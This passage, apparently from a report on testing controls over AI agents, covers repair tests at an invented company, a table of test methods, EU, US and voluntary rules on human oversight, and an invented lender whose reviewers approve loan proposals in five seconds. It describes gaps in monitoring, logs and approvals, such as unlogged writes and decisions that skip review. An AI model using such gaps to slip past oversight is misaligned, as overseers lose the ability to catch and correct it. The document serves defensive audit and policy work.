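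Larch can't repair every gap at once. The supplier of the support software won't offer a limit on merges until spring, so the head of support accepts that risk until 31 March 2027. Until then, a colleague checks the day's merges every evening. On that date, the head of support has to arrange a repair or accept the risk again by name. Without an expiry date, the exception would probably stay in place after everyone who remembered the reason for it had left.

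To prove that a repair works, Larch has to attempt the harmful effect safely. Before the repair, staff confirm that the agent can delete a marked, invented customer through the script. Afterwards, they try again from every configuration of the agent, and the database should refuse each time. They read the error message to check that the database refused the attempt, since a network fault could also make it fail. They also try other commands with the same effect, because Salomon and colleagues point out that the disappearance of one command doesn't show that the exposure is gone. Finally, they check that ordinary merges still work, because if the repair breaks the agent's normal job, someone will soon give the script its old account back.

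### Evidence, costs and outside help

Some of the methods are better tested on AI agents than others. The staff days given below are assumptions for Larch and don't include time spent on repairs.

| Method | Evidence so far | Cost to Larch |
|---|---|---|
| STPA and route tracing | Long use in aviation and some at Google; only demonstrations for AI agents | 15 days |
| Log comparison | Helped to reconstruct one published case; no measure of how many gaps it finds | 2 days |
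| Seeded requests | Tested as a way to measure reviewers; not shown to improve people who approve agents' actions | 5 days, spread over three weeks |
| Replay against sequence rules | Tested on benchmarks, with some missed violations and false alarms | 4 days |
| Removal tests | Helped Anthropic to trace one drop in quality to lines in a prompt | 3 days, plus the cost of 1,400 runs |
| Stop rehearsal | Proposed here as a direct check; Reid and colleagues give no results for the stop controls | 2 days |
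| Exposure record | Proposed; Salomon and colleagues list its benefits as hypotheses to test | Half a day per gap |

The six tests take 31 days in total. A company with less time could start with the log comparison and the stop rehearsal, which together take four days and measure its own systems directly. STPA takes the longest but is the only test that starts from the harm, so it is worth doing for any agent that could cause damage the company can't undo.

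Google analyses incidents and near misses with a companion method called CAST, which works backwards from what happened. Larch could apply CAST to the four leaks from the replay.

Larch's own staff can do most of this work, but they share the assumptions behind the controls. Someone from another department can run the seeded requests and the rehearsal at little extra cost. Outside testers are worth paying for when an agent can cause irreversible harm or change its own monitoring, or when the only staff able to test a control are the people who built it. Outside testers need real access to be useful, and METR and Redwood Research had it when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. If a route runs through a supplier's system, Larch needs the supplier's agreement before anyone tests it.

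## Do laws and standards reach these gaps?

Larch chose to test its controls. Laws and standards could make such tests compulsory, but many only require a company to have a control. For example, a company can comply with a rule requiring a trained person to approve an agent's decisions by putting that person in place. Someone would have to measure how many bad decisions the person stops if the rule required them to stop most of them.

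### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. An agent that edits code or merges customer records would usually fall outside that category, so the duties below probably would not apply to Larch or to most of the coding agents described so far.

*Article 14*, the European Commission's official text on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. But people can know about a bias and still give in to it, and the article doesn't set a minimum share of bad outputs that overseers must catch.

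Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Even this rule doesn't set how accurate those people must be, and two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and they must monitor the system. They must also keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, if those logs are under their control. This leaves two gaps in the record:

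- A supplier's logs may be outside the deployer's control, as with the courier's tool server in the earlier example.
- Even a complete copy of the agent's log can omit actions, like the 130 database writes that Larch found.

Article 26 does little about incomplete inventories. It requires public bodies to check that a high-risk system is in the EU database before they use it, but it doesn't require private companies to search for agents they don't know about.

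None of these duties applies yet. Companies had been preparing for August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

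Systems already in use on those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender that starts using an agent in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years while its developers give the agent more tools and wider permissions. It is unclear whether a dozen small changes would together count as significant, or whether wider permissions count as a design change.

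The same regulation shows that EU lawmakers can require results. It bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. An explanatory recital describes these as safeguards that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. Article 14 has no comparable test for human oversight.

### US banking guidance

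US bank regulators' main guidance on models doesn't cover agents. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with two other regulators in April, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on them, so banks remain responsible for their agents. The guidance isn't enforceable even for ordinary models, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

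SR 26-2 excludes agents, but its methods for ordinary models would suit them well. It describes comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, which directly checks whether the model works. It also recommends assessing risk across models that interact or share data and assumptions. A bank that follows the guidance might compare its credit model's predictions with actual defaults every year, yet never run a similar check on the agent that uses those predictions to move money.

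In November 2026, one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general.) *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), an account by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists six areas for examiners to consider. One of them, assurance, covers evidence that controls still work, including results from simulated attacks and independent reviews.

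Under the framework, examiners can also consider whether reviewers have the expertise, information, time and authority to refuse an action, and whether a high volume of approvals undermines the review. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its prompts or its supplier's model can change. New permissions can also make an agent riskier even when the model stays the same.

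This comes closer to requiring proof than Article 14, but it creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its effect will depend on what examiners ask. In October, regulators were already asking banks how they limit, monitor, approve and audit agents' actions and how they would shut an agent down, according to the Reuters report *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

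| Gap | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | SR 26-2 (excludes agents) | OCC framework for examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Registration check for public bodies only | Describes a model inventory as common practice | Covers authorised uses, users and access |
| Approval quality | Overseers must be competent and able to intervene; no catch rate | Independent experts challenge the model, not single actions | Considers reviewers' time, information and authority |
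| Monitoring coverage | Deployers must monitor and keep logs; no minimum share of actions | Checks whether a model still performs as expected | Considers whether the bank can detect and contain failures |
| Sequences of actions | Only a general duty to enable overseers to detect anomalies | Covers interactions among models, not the order of actions | Covers an agent's limits and when it must escalate |
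| Combined changes | Older systems become subject to the rules after a significant design change | Validation depends partly on the scope of changes | Covers gradual growth in scope and changes by suppliers |

Laws and standards are least specific about sequences of actions. A regulator could apply the general duties to such sequences, but an agent that reads a confidential file and then emails a supplier would not clearly break any provision in the table.

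### Voluntary standards

The voluntary standards are even more general, so which gaps they cover depends on the controls and tests a company chooses. NIST, the US standards institute, has a framework that divides AI risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. Joshi and colleagues observe that it sets out what controls should achieve but deliberately leaves open how to enforce them while an agent runs. NIST has also started an initiative on standards for agents but is still writing them.

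AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, includes the objective "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". Leaving the method open is sensible, because a read-only credential and an approval step can both serve that objective. But the objective alone doesn't specify how many unauthorised actions an auditor should attempt, or how many may succeed before the agent fails the audit. A customer who sees a certificate should ask for those numbers and which version of the agent the auditor tested.

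ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to assess and treat AI risks. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) object that the standard gives little guidance on turning a broad aim such as accuracy into something measurable. They work for an audit firm that sells this service, but the objection is fair. A company could assess its risks thoroughly, record "human approval" as the treatment and never find out how many dangerous actions its reviewers approve.

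Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The authority asks organisations to decide which actions need a person's approval and to check regularly that this oversight still works. The regular checks matter more for approval quality, but a company can skip them without penalty.

### A lender that complies on paper

Suppose it is 2028 and Brindle, an invented lender in the EU, uses an agent to assess loan applications. The agent proposes to accept or refuse each one, and one of two reviewers must confirm the proposal. Both reviewers have completed a course that covers automation bias. They can overrule or stop the agent, and Brindle keeps the agent's logs for a year.

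Each reviewer receives 500 proposals a day and spends an average of five seconds on each, or about 42 minutes in total. Reading an application properly takes four minutes, so reading all 500 would take more than 33 hours. The reviewers confirm 99.5% of proposals.

An auditor who asks for evidence of human oversight will receive the policy, the training certificates and a log with a name and time for every confirmation. If the auditor checks 25 confirmations for a name and a time, all 25 will pass, but this check can establish only that somebody clicked.

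Reassessing the 25 applications would be better but could easily miss the problem. If 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 60% chance of containing no wrong ones (0.98²⁵). The auditor would need 149 applications for a 95% chance of including at least one. Planting wrong proposals, as Larch did with its supervisors, avoids this risk because the auditor knows the sample contains errors.

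The high confirmation rate alone doesn't prove that the reviewers are careless. To judge the control, the auditor needs several kinds of evidence together.

| What the auditor needs to know | Evidence | Result at Brindle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether reviewers have time to read | Proposals per person and time spent on each | 500 a day at five seconds each |
| Whether they catch bad proposals | Planted tests, including how often reviewers refuse good proposals | Caught 6 of 60 bad proposals; refused 1 of 60 good ones |
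| Whether every decision reaches them | Final decisions in the loan system matched with confirmations | 1,100 decisions but 1,000 confirmations on the same day |
| Whether the results are current | Date of the tests and a list of later changes | Two new tools and a new model since the tests |
| Whether anyone acted on the results | Repairs, their owners and repeat tests | None |

The third row shows a separate gap in coverage. About 9% of decisions never reached a reviewer, and those decisions would not appear in the confirmation log.

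A regulator might still find that Brindle broke the law. It could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in five seconds per loan, or that reviewers with 33 hours of reading a day lack the "necessary support". Articles 14 and 26 are broad enough for either argument, but the regulator would need the timings and test results to make it. An article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises deployers to have evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and escalate problems. Brindle could produce much of that evidence without measuring its reviewers.

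### General duties or measured results

General duties adapt to new technology better than specific rules do. If a 2025 law had required a person to approve every command a coding agent runs, companies would have had to keep human reviewers in 2026, even though an automated reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. A general duty to control the agent would have let companies switch to automated review.

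Detailed rules can also encourage paperwork. The guidance that SR 26-2 replaced led banks to spend heavily on regular validation cycles and documentation, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Regulators had come to think that banks, especially small ones, were applying it more rigidly than intended. But the old guidance was not meant as a checklist, which suggests that general duties can encourage paperwork too. Companies that are unsure what will satisfy an examiner may produce whatever is easiest to document.

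Both the EU and the US are moving towards flexibility. Steptoe reports that the European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and will publish guidance instead. In the US, an American Banker article criticizes SR 26-2 for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. Banks can use that freedom to choose better controls, but careless ones can choose controls that only look good on paper.

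When no rule requires testing, a company that tests can end up worse off than one that doesn't. If Brindle plants 60 bad proposals and its reviewers miss 54, a regulator or a customer's lawyer could use the record of that result against it. A competitor that never tests has only policies and certificates on file. A rule requiring both companies to test would remove the competitor's advantage, especially if it gave them time to fix what they found.

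But requiring a number would not be enough, because the result depends heavily on the test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show this with published results for an old model, GPT-4-0314. The test placed people's email addresses in the model's input and checked whether the model revealed them. It revealed none when simply asked, 51% after one example of such a disclosure and 84% after three. Seven frameworks or standards cover this risk, and a company free to choose its own test could report 0% under any of them.

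A better rule would let the company choose its controls but require it to report their miss rate, false alarm rate and coverage. The company would also have to report how it ran the tests, how many it ran and which version of the agent it tested. The regulator could set minimum test conditions for the most harmful actions, such as payments and loan refusals, and let the company set them for reversible actions. Complying would cost more than writing a policy document, and small companies might struggle to run enough tests. The approach is also unproven, since the EU duties don't apply yet and the US framework for examiners is only a month old.
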